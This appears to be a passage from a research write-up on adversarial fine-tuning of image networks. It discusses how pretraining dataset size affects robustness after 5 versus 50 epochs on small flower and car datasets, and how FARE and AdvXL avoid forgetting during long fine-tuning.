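After five epochs of adversarial fine-tuning, the networks pretrained on larger datasets were behind the standard ImageNet-1K network, but after 50 epochs they were 6 to 11 points ahead. An ordinary network needs time to become robust before its better features can help.

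Fifty epochs is still little training on datasets this small. The experiments updated the weights once per 1,042 images, so 50 epochs gave about 50 updates on the flower dataset and about 350 on the car dataset, the largest. The five-epoch runs had only about five updates on the flower dataset, which probably explains their low scores.

Longer adversarial fine-tuning could therefore widen the advantage of larger pretraining datasets at first and erase it later. A network trained for hundreds of thousands of updates on millions of adversarial images may retain little from its ordinary pretraining. Nobody seems to have compared several pretraining datasets over such long fine-tuning. FARE avoids this forgetting in CLIP by keeping the fine-tuned encoder's embeddings close to the original ones, and AdvXL avoids it by training on adversarial web images during pretraining.
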